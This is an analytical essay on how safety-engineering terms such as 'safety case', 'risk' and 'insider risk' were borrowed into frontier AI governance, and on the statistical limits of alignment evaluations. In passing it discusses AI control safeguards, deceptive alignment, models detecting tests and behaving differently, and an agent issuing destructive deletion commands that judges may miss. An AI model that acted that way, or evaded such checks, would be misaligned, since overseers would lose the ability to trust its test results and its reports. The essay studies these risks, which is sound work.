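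A team following this approach finishes only when it has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to AI and proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, because new attacks and weaknesses will keep appearing after a model's release.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that people record defeaters in an ad hoc way, often without noting who raised a doubt or why someone dismissed it. A company could exploit this by raising easy doubts and answering them to project false confidence. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, with details such as its source, its scope and the risk that remains. They have tried the cards only on two case studies of their own, so it isn't yet clear how well other teams would use them.

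### How AI researchers took up the idea

In a 2024 paper that considered only catastrophes, Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer might use in a safety case. The developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that had proved credible. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out what safety cases for frontier models might look like. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

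Researchers have mostly published sketches and templates rather than complete safety cases for particular products. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot unacceptably increase the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first lists how a model could contribute to an attack, then devises *proxy tasks*, which are test problems that stand in for the real ones. After deciding how to run the tests, the developer argues that the risk is low because the model performs poorly on them.

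The defeaters for such an argument are that the list of routes to harm may be incomplete, that a real attack may not require success at the tasks, and that the testers may have failed to get the model's best performance. A developer can answer some of these doubts by giving the model better tools and more attempts, but will have to answer them again when someone invents a better tool.

Other sketches apply when a model is already capable of harm. One, by researchers at the Institute and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns *AI control*. This term refers to safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them. The rental company's safety case uses the same reasoning, since its guard should stop a bad deletion whatever the agent's reasons. Another sketch uses debate between two models and aims to support a claim about a model's honesty.

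Buhl and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence but change its definition slightly. They describe a system that is "safe enough to deploy in a given way", whereas the Ministry's wording concerns use in an operating environment, and that use may last for decades. A reader of the newer wording may think mainly of the day a company decides whether to release a model.

### What the York engineers think is missing

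Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that this change of emphasis extends well beyond the definition. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment decisions and consider a model's safety within a "deployment window". The York team replies that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only part of the argument, so a developer who just tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has done much less.

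A safety case covering a language model's whole life might begin with the choice of training text, since leaving out some material on weapons could limit what the model learns. Before building a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether its reasoning would be harder for people to follow. The case would then cover training, testing, release, monitoring and withdrawal.

The York team is right that these decisions belong in a safety case, but the comparison with aerospace makes the remedy look easier than it is. Aircraft engineers can use a design decision as evidence because they know fairly well how it affects the aircraft. AI developers know much less about how a choice of training data will affect a model's behaviour, so records of careful decisions would support a weaker conclusion. This is also partly why they rely on late testing.

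The York team also criticises the structure of the cyber template, in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The rental company would make the same mistake if it put its practice results directly beneath the claim that the agent is safe. The missing step is easy to add to a diagram, but it matters because it is where the developer would have to explain why the test tasks represent real attacks. No finite set of tests could show that a system poses no risk at all.

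The team's third complaint is that the hazard analysis is thin, because most AI safety cases begin from dangerous capabilities instead of a risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues add that engineers in other industries can derive safety requirements from standards, but frontier AI has few of them. A reviewer may therefore have no agreed list of requirements to check an AI developer's safety case against.

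AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that this history is no reason to trust the AI version if it leaves out the methods those industries rely on. Their argument seems sound, and a developer could answer it only by keeping the methods or offering separate evidence that the new version works.

AI researchers have a partial defence, which the York team largely acknowledges. Buhl and colleagues discuss steps throughout a system's life, drawing on engineering practice. Hilton and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, discuss risk assessment and measures during development. They list open problems, including which notation to use, what the main claim should be and how far current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues reply that the treatment is brief. They also object that Hilton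 and colleagues' idea of a separate "pretraining safety case" splits up a process whose stages affect one another.

The last objection, to splitting a safety case, is weaker, because splitting does harm only if nobody checks how the parts fit together. Engineers often analyse components as well as whole systems, and McDermid and colleagues proposed separate arguments for a model and for each product that uses it.

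The two groups also disagree about *risk cases*. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a case that a system is dangerous alongside the developer's case that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The name may confuse engineers, but the idea has support within their field. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, recommend counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion.

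The York team outlines its own safety case for a frontier model. The main claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the supporting arguments cover controls on two hazardous events: deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) and help with weapons of mass destruction. Each argument covers development, deployment and the period afterwards, so the outline shows how a through-life case could look. It does not specify what counts as a catastrophic impact or how likely one may be, so the main claim falls short of the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition.

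### Who sets the target

Khlaaf and West make a more basic objection: a safety case shows whether a system meets a target and can't be used to choose the target. They cite an earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company would base a "robustness target" on a safety case. They argue that this reverses the correct order, in which society decides how much risk it will accept, risk analysis turns that decision into a threshold, and the safety case shows that the system stays below it.

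The rental company decided beforehand to tolerate one loss in 1,000 years, so its guard could miss no more than one command in 500. Suppose tests show that the guard misses one in 100. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 1/100 a year, or one in 200 years, and the safety case fails. If the company could choose its target while writing the case, it might choose one loss in 200 years, and the case would succeed with the same guard.

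A safety case may still have to include a justification for its target. The 2019 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard lists a justification for the choice of main claim among the contents of an assurance case, and Khlaaf and West agree that the case must show its targets to be well founded. The rental company might cite a limit that its insurer or customers had accepted. DeepMind's wording could in principle mean something similar, with the developer working out how strong its safeguards must be to meet an existing limit. But no public body has set a numerical limit for frontier models, so a company that works this way is probably setting its own.

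Khlaaf and West also object that AI companies treat the safety case as a safeguard in itself. A safety case reduces risk only indirectly, by leading someone to find and fix a problem. They think the case should include established hazard analysis, and that replacing this analysis with AI red teaming makes the case much weaker.

### Paper safety and risk reports

Safety engineers have long known that a safety case can become an exercise in paperwork. The standard British example is the Nimrod, a military aircraft whose loss over Afghanistan in 2006 led to an independent review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. Outside contractors had worked on the Nimrod's safety case in 2004 and 2005. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that this work produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe but left obvious risks unidentified. He said the result was "a culture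 of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

Haddon-Cave's list of faults included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and an assumption from the start that it was safe. Some of these faults persist elsewhere. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that safety cases for offshore installations now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving users a short statement of why a system is safe and where and how they may use it.

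*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) doubts that AI companies should make safety cases the main way they inform the public. Researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe may reason less well about whether it is. The company would probably go ahead even if they couldn't produce a good case, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

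Greenblatt would prefer a *risk report*, which gathers the important evidence for and against danger without having to reach a verdict. It would describe incidents, breaches of the company's own commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would review the report and any redactions. The rental company's report would include the ten practice runs in which the agent issued a destructive command, even if the guard would have blocked all ten.

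The obvious reply is that safety cases put the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about powerful AI may be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for results that would embarrass them. If companies must argue that a model is safe, missing evidence counts against release, whereas it helps them if critics must show that the model is dangerous. Greenblatt accepts that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that a bad case would stop a developer from going ahead. He still wants developers to admit when they can no longer make a convincing case. They might also include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

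Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore repeating an old debate about paper safety. They describe well how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will write under commercial pressure. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft supports his worry, because the rules required one and the people involved still produced a bad one. Risk reports are subject to the same pressure, as Greenblatt concedes. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval would probably improve either document more than a change of format would.

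Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, describes the first as 104 pages long and organised by type of catastrophe. The report informs the decision to release a model but doesn't automatically determine it. The commentary recommends adding a section that lists the risks the company did not consider and explains why, which would at least let readers see gaps in the hazard analysis. Publication also lets outsiders check the reports, as the evaluation group METR did with part of one in October 2026.

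### A claim with a specification and a claim without one

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, which is much stronger support than any safety case for a frontier model can give. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these proofs as definitive, and treat testing and manual review as weaker methods for cases where a proof isn't feasible.

Suppose a supplier has proved that test programs built from a library (a collection of code that other programs use) never crash with a memory error. The table compares this claim with the claim that a model is aligned, using the parts of a claim given in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard.

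| Part of the claim | Proof for the library | "This model is aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Crashing with a memory error | Pursuing the goals its developers intend |
| Limit | Never | Usually unstated |
| Conditions | Single-threaded test programs, any input up to a set size | Usually unstated; perhaps every possible use |
| Period | As long as the code stays the same | Usually unstated |

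The first claim is precise enough for a computer to check every step of the proof. A reader can also tell that it doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once or inputs above the limit, and that a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost even though its measuring unit did what its specification required.

The second claim is hard even to state. Developers can list some intended goals, but not what those goals require in every situation, and there is no agreed way to identify a model's goals from its internal workings. Testers therefore measure something narrower, such as how often the model cheats on a set of tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this *measured* claim from the *useful* claim that people want to infer from it. Random sampling connects the two for the guard, since 1,500 successes in representative tests support a stated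 failure rate, but alignment has no comparable theory for inferring a model's goals from good behaviour in tests.

Developers can make progress by replacing parts of the claim with ones they can specify. Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* hope to do this on a large scale by combining a formal statement of what is safe, a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks one against the other. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal but point out that it explicitly covers only three of their eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis and the validation of requirements, where they think most of the difficulty lies.

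The rental company could still ask for a proof that its guard never approves a deletion of more than 500 records, which would be better evidence than 1,500 tests. But the proof would not show that 500 was a sensible limit, or that the agent had merged the right two customers.

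## How the new meanings spread, and whether they are misuse

Changed definitions often spread by citation. Somebody adapts an engineering term for one paper, other researchers cite that paper instead of the engineering standard, and an official report then cites those researchers. The definition of a safety case went through these stages between March 2024 and July 2026. The wording at each stage shows what people dropped and what they later put back.

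### The safety case, from two papers to an international report

Both papers' definitions derive in some form from the UK Ministry of Defence's, which concerns a system that is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They narrowed "significant harm" to a catastrophe. Developers would have to estimate that the chance of a catastrophe was below some threshold, for example 0.1%, during a *deployment window*, the period for which the system operates. They warned that this definition was specific to their document and that other people might apply the term to harms such as bias.

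In October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, went back to the Ministry's definition but left out the "given application". In their abstract, they require a system to be "safe enough in a given operational context". They explain in a footnote that this context need not be a specific use, and that for frontier AI it will often be widespread deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. Engineers normally state the context to limit the claim, but a context that covers almost anything the public might do with a chatbot hardly limits it. Buhl and colleagues did ask developers to state other conditions, such as who has access and how far the system may improve before somebody has to write a new case.

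Both papers also gave an example of a tolerable risk. Clymer and colleagues used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per deployment window, while Buhl and colleagues used a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the deployment window lasts a year, the first figure is ten thousand times higher than the second. The figures were only illustrations, but a reader who finds "safety case" in a later document that gives no number can't tell which figure is closer to the risk that document's authors would accept.

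Feakins and colleagues trace the influence of the two papers to the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. For the companies, the influence probably ran in both directions. Buhl and colleagues named both companies among the developers already interested in safety cases, so their paper can't have started that interest.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) kept more of the older meaning of "safety case" than its sources did. It described a developer who identifies hazards and shows that the product stays within risk thresholds set by a regulator. In the same month, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) called the AI safety case "a new version", concerned with whether catastrophic outcomes are unlikely. By March, a treaty proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), was citing the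 international report and Buhl and colleagues on safety cases. In May, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) cited only AI researchers for its definition.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, followed in June. Under its definition, developers use a safety case to "convincingly demonstrate that their system is safe". That sentence mentions neither a setting nor a tolerable level of risk, but the next one calls for an assessment of the full life cycle, which the York engineers criticise AI researchers for neglecting.

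Two documents from 2026 restored part of what had been dropped. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the phrase "acceptably safe in a given operational context". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) replaced "demonstrate" with "argue", required developers to state their assumptions, and added a citation to Ibrahim Habli, one of the York engineers. "Argue" is more accurate because an argument can fail. It is unclear whether the York criticism prompted the change.

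| Definition | What the case must show | Setting | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | The system is safe | A given application and operating environment | None needed |
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | A catastrophe is unlikely | A specific setting, for a deployment window | A study of six British industries |
| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | The system is safe enough | An operational context, which may be open-ended | The Ministry |
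| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, June 2025 | The system is safe | Not stated | The two 2024 papers |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | The system is acceptably safe | A given operational context | None in the glossary |
| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | The system is safe, under stated assumptions | Not stated | The two 2024 papers and two later ones, including Habli's |

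These international documents also define other borrowed terms differently. The 2026 report's glossary defines a robust system as one that behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, while the 2025 Singapore Consensus defines it as one that continues to behave as intended. Suppose the car-rental company's coding agent always removes duplicate accounts as staff intended, however they phrase the request, but locks the customer table each time. It is robust under the Singapore Consensus's definition, but arguably not under the glossary's. The Singapore Consensus also defines assurance as a process of determining whether a system performs as expected. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as grounds for confidence, which can still be poor after a company completes that process.

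### Words in laws and agreements

A legal definition is harder to correct than one in a research paper because it stays in force until legislators amend it. The EU AI Act defines "risk" as engineers do, but it gives "systemic risk" a new definition, which covers risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities", and warns readers about the difference. A model that could help someone build a weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act but not, for that reason alone, under the report's definition.

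The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must justify in a report why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case that lists its defeaters. But developers choose their own criteria for "acceptable", which the EU's AI Office can question.

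California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it requires frontier developers to share how they govern AI and reduce its risks. Its term "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) if the theft causes death or injury. Security engineers would call the theft a security breach and the injury a safety failure.

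The California law also sets a different threshold for "catastrophic" risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The top category in the American military standard starts at one death or $10 million in damage, while Buhl and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An official who assumes the word means the same thing in each document could misjudge the scale of harm by a factor of a hundred or more.

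American federal policy has also borrowed from accounting. Six AI companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

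Financial auditors check a company's accounts against published accounting rules, so other people know what the auditors' opinion means. The AI auditors may at first have no agreed rules to check against. "Internal controls" is also ambiguous. To an accountant it means procedures such as requiring two signatures on a large payment, but in AI research "control" means safeguards against the model itself. An auditor could approve the first kind without examining the second. There is also little experience to draw on. Bengio and colleagues report that audits of how AI organisations manage safety are not common.

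The accord's title uses a word whose meaning has changed. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order issued on the day of the accord told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition. Official wording like this can disappear quickly, as the definition of red teaming in Executive Order 14110 did.

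### One Chinese word for safety and security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise national security and criminal misuse. The change is much harder to express in Chinese than in English, because Chinese technical writers use *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

Zhao describes how laws and standards have made this usage permanent. Chinese standards call functional safety a kind of *anquan*, and the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law use the same word for their subjects. Three national standards for connected vehicles have "cybersecurity" in their English titles and "information *anquan*" in their Chinese ones. The usage causes the most difficulty for researchers who study how safety and security interact. "Security-informed safety", the study of how attacks can undermine a safety case, translates as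 something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims that engineers have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker could undermine this claim by getting past the signature check on remote software updates and installing one that alters a threshold in the car's perception system. Reviewers who hear only of an *anquan* problem may not ask for evidence that the signature check works, or for controls on the software supply chain. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence that a real review has gone wrong in this way.

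Zhao acknowledges that Chinese engineers know the difference between safety and security, but they have to explain it afresh each time. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for the protection of people and institutions, whereas *anfang*, a more familiar candidate, suggests burglar alarms and cameras. Writers would still cite laws and standards by their official names and add the new term in a note.

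Zhao considers the strongest objection to be that the existing names are too well established to change. Zhao replies that this also makes the problem urgent, and cites work by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star on how classifications affect what an organisation notices once people build them into forms and procedures. If an incident form has a single box for *anquan*, nobody can later count accidents and attacks separately. Zhao doesn't insist on the new word, and expects it to die out if it doesn't make communication easier.

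### The charge of safety revisionism

Khlaaf and West think the problem is worse than confusion. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They worry mainly about military buyers, who already have standards in which terms such as "safety case" have a settled meaning. A developer that uses these terms signals that its product meets the standards. A *duty holder*, the defence term for someone responsible for managing risk, may believe this and approve a system with "only a veneer of safety".

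Khlaaf and West do not make it entirely clear whether they are alleging bad faith. They allow at one point that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent, but they also refer to terminology "intended to signal compliance". Showing intent would require evidence about motives, whereas showing inadvertent weakening would require only evidence about how people read the words, and would be serious enough if true.

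Khlaaf and West also describe a harm to the reputation of safety itself. They quote a speech by the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that building things such as reliable power plants would. They point out that safety engineering is part of what makes a power plant reliable, and they blame AI researchers for detaching the word "safety" from that work. They may be partly right, but the speech doesn't show where Vance's view of safety came from, and politicians complained about safety rules long before anyone redefined the term.

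The closest Khlaaf and West come to a practical example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to devise a way of evaluating foundation models for military use. According to them, it evaluated capabilities instead of building on traditional safety practice, and it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. This shows that a defence body adopted the newer approach, but to support the charge it would also have to show that officials mistook the new approach for the old one. Khlaaf and West also cite Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who was evidently not misled. She said that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were not recommended for operational use.

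### What would show that readers were misled

Researchers could test the charge of misuse because it concerns what readers believe. The best evidence would be a record of an approval in which an official relied on a term such as "safety case" to infer something the developer had never shown. An accident investigation might uncover such a record, as the Nimrod review did for a conventional safety case.

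An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give 200 procurement officials an account of the same test, with half reading "the supplier red-teamed the model" and half reading "the supplier's staff tried to make the model give harmful answers". Each official would then say whether the supplier had measured how fast it would notice an intrusion. If 60 of the first hundred said yes and only 15 of the second, the term would have misled many of the first group. The researchers should also ask whether the officials would buy the product, since a mistaken belief matters less if it doesn't affect the decision.

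The evidence is thin. Feakins and colleagues discuss a paper by Bowen and colleagues, who took a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard to mean that evaluators need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". But the Ministry expects work on safety to continue until a system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues think this impression may have come from AI safety cases, but accept that Bowen and colleagues may simply have misread the older idea. Either way, Bowen and colleagues trusted safety cases too little, the opposite of the error that worries Khlaaf and West.

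For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, a study of people who build products on other companies' models, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, surveyed 86 and analysed 874 reported incidents. They observe that the terminology of safety "has fractured", and chose to study "AI failures" partly to avoid the ambiguity. The developers were generally well aware of what could go wrong, but often did too little when preparing a project and choosing a model. The developers mainly complained about a lack of guidance from policy and regulation, but poor documentation was also a problem. Borrowed terms might contribute to poor documentation, but Gao and colleagues did not test for that.

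There appears to be no public record of an official approving an AI system because of one of these terms. That is only weak evidence against the charge, since hardly anyone has looked and both companies and armed forces keep many approvals confidential. For now, the charge is a plausible prediction. California's SB 53 may lead to some evidence, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A dispute under that rule could depend on what a term such as "safety case" led people to believe.

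### The case for letting words change

Technical words have always moved between fields. Zhao mentions "firewall", which comes from building, and "sandbox", which comes from children's play. Buildings and networks are so different that people are unlikely to confuse the two meanings of "firewall". Confusion is more likely with "safety case", because an AI company may offer one to the same ministry that defined the term for its aircraft.

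Safety engineers have changed their own terms too. Buhl and colleagues recount how safety cases spread from energy, petrochemicals and transport to defence, software and self-driving vehicles. The meaning of "safety" has also widened. Gao and colleagues note that the international standard IEC 61508 concerns physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment, whereas UL 3115, a 2026 guideline, also covers purely digital products such as customer-service chatbots. Applying the word to new kinds of harm therefore can't alone be revisionism.

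The older fields disagree among themselves as well. Their specialists define robustness in more than one way, and they differ on whether a fault leads to an error or the other way round, and on whether defence in depth requires independent layers. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad, while the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers only harm. The traditional safety case is also an unproven benchmark. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

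This weakens any claim that AI developers have departed from one correct usage, but they still need to define their terms. An engineer who calls a controller robust can cite the standard that defines the word that way, and a reader who prefers another standard can see exactly how the two definitions differ.

A loose word can also help people work together. Lin and colleagues, who want a strict division between AI safety and AI security, grant that the broad use of "AI safety" can be useful in public discussion and high-level policy. In 1989, Star and James Griesemer used the term *boundary objects* for things that several communities share but each understands in its own way. The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of competing companies. John McDermid, the York safety engineer, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,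 whose glossary has an entry for the hazard analysis method STPA. A narrower title might have kept some of these people away, although it is hard to know how much the word helped.

When people understand a term differently, problems appear once they have to act on what they agreed. American and Chinese officials could promise to share research on AI *anquan* while one side was thinking of accidents and the other of cyberattacks.

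A reasonable test of misuse is whether someone relies on a term's old reputation to support a claim that the new work doesn't justify. By that test, a changed definition is harmless if its author announces the change and argues for the new method on its merits. Clymer and colleagues announced theirs, but they also drew on the old reputation by introducing the safety case as a method that six British industries use. Companies that use the term in a safety framework without defining it are more open to the charge of misuse, because their readers can judge the term only by its reputation.

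### Repairs to the vocabulary

Standards bodies have begun to deal with some of this. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in systems that perform safety functions, and they have been developing a more detailed follow-up specification, TS 22440. They start from the engineers' meaning of safety and consider what AI changes, so their work should be easier to reconcile with existing practice than definitions that AI researchers wrote for themselves.

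NIST, the American standards institute, has taken a more descriptive approach. Its glossary *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023) collects definitions of the same term from different sources, which helps readers see disagreements but doesn't settle them. A 2025 NIST taxonomy gives standard names to the ways people attack machine-learning systems, so it covers security much better than safety.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have the task with the most legal weight, because their joint committee on AI has been writing standards to support the EU AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The committee can't just copy the international standards on managing AI risk, because those mostly use the ISO 31000 meaning of risk, in which the objectives at stake may be the company's own, while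 the Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

There are gaps in other languages too. According to Zhao, China's 2022 standard on AI terminology offers no generally accepted translation of "AI assurance".

SB 53 gives the largest developers a reason to use a good standard, because it requires them to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. In the meantime, developers could adopt something like Zhao's rule for *anbao* and add a short note to the familiar term, such as "Red-teamed (model outputs only, no test of our response to an attack)". This would prevent the mistake that the experiment with procurement officials is designed to detect.

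### Models as insiders

The borrowing continues. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's influence, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

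In security, insider risk includes honest mistakes as well as betrayal, so the term suits the rental company's agent quite well. Nobody has to decide whether the agent means harm. Security also has useful methods for managing this risk. Bengio and colleagues include several in a companion report on AI agents, such as giving each agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable to it, keeping records others can audit, and being able to interrupt it.

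Other parts of the old practice don't transfer to AI agents. Employers check an insider's past, and employees know they could lose their jobs or go to prison. An agent has no comparable career to check, and there is little reason to expect the threat of dismissal to deter it. A thousand companies may also run copies of one model with the same flaw, whereas human insiders differ from one another. Agents can also act faster than people. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so being able to stop the agent mid-task would have saved the records only if somebody had been watching at that moment.

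## What alignment evaluations establish

People could conclude too much from an alignment evaluation even if everybody agreed on what the borrowed words mean. Some limits on what an evaluation can establish come from arithmetic that applies to all testing. Others arise because a language model can sometimes detect a test and may then behave differently.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the supplier of the car-rental company's coding agent retrains it and sets it 1,000 new practice tasks, and this time the agent issues no destructive command. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that seldom fails will often get through 1,000 tasks without failing. If it fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set that chance at 5% and work out how large *p* could be:

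(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. An agent with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so a clean run is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. By the same rule, the 1,500 tests of the company's guard supported a failure rate below one in 500.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million tasks a day |
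|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The rental company makes only 1,000 requests a year, so at the rate in the first row it could see three destructive commands a year. If one in twenty of those also destroyed the backups, the company could lose everything about once in seven years. The same test result is a much larger problem for a supplier with a million tasks a day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

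In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to a flight system that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Measuring that rate by testing one copy would take about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could test whether the versions fail independently at such low rates.

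Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no other grounds for confidence should give a program that has run for *t* hours without failing only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours. By this rule, the coding agent would have an even chance of completing its next 1,000 tasks without a failure, and about one chance in 1,000 of completing the next million. Evidence about how engineers designed and built the program can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could ever justify a figure as extreme as one in a billion.

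AI developers have some advantages in measuring failure rates. They can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so 30,000 practice tasks may take only a few days. For most purposes, they also don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If a developer publishes the number of tests completed without a failure, readers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, so borrowed engineering terms don't hide the limits of the evidence. But the bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, the judge recognises failures, and the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

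### Whether the tests resemble use

The *n* in the formula is the number of independent tests drawn from the work the agent will do. If the supplier wrote 20 situations and reworded each one 50 times, and the agent handles every rewording of a situation alike, the 1,000 tasks count as only 20, and the bound rises to about 14%. The clean run also gives no evidence about any kind of request that the supplier never tested, such as merging accounts while a backup is running. If such requests make up 1% of real use, an agent handling a million tasks a day would receive 10,000 of them daily.

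Evaluators often deliberately test models under conditions that differ from ordinary use. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. These conditions are sensible for finding out what a model can do, but they make the result a poor estimate of how often a customer would see the same behaviour.

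A developer can also be wrong about its own product. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to reduce chemical and biological risks, and made its rating of those risks less favourable for that period. A test with the classifier working would not have described the product people were using during those months.

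Experience after release can partly make up for unrepresentative tests. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence about frequent, visible harms, but it reveals little about rare or unnoticed ones, and a developer can't have it before the first release.

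### Whether the judge catches failures

If the judge detects only a share *c* of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*cn*). If it misses half the destructive commands, for example, the supplier's 0.3% becomes 0.6%. For most judges *c* is unknown, particularly for failures a model might conceal.

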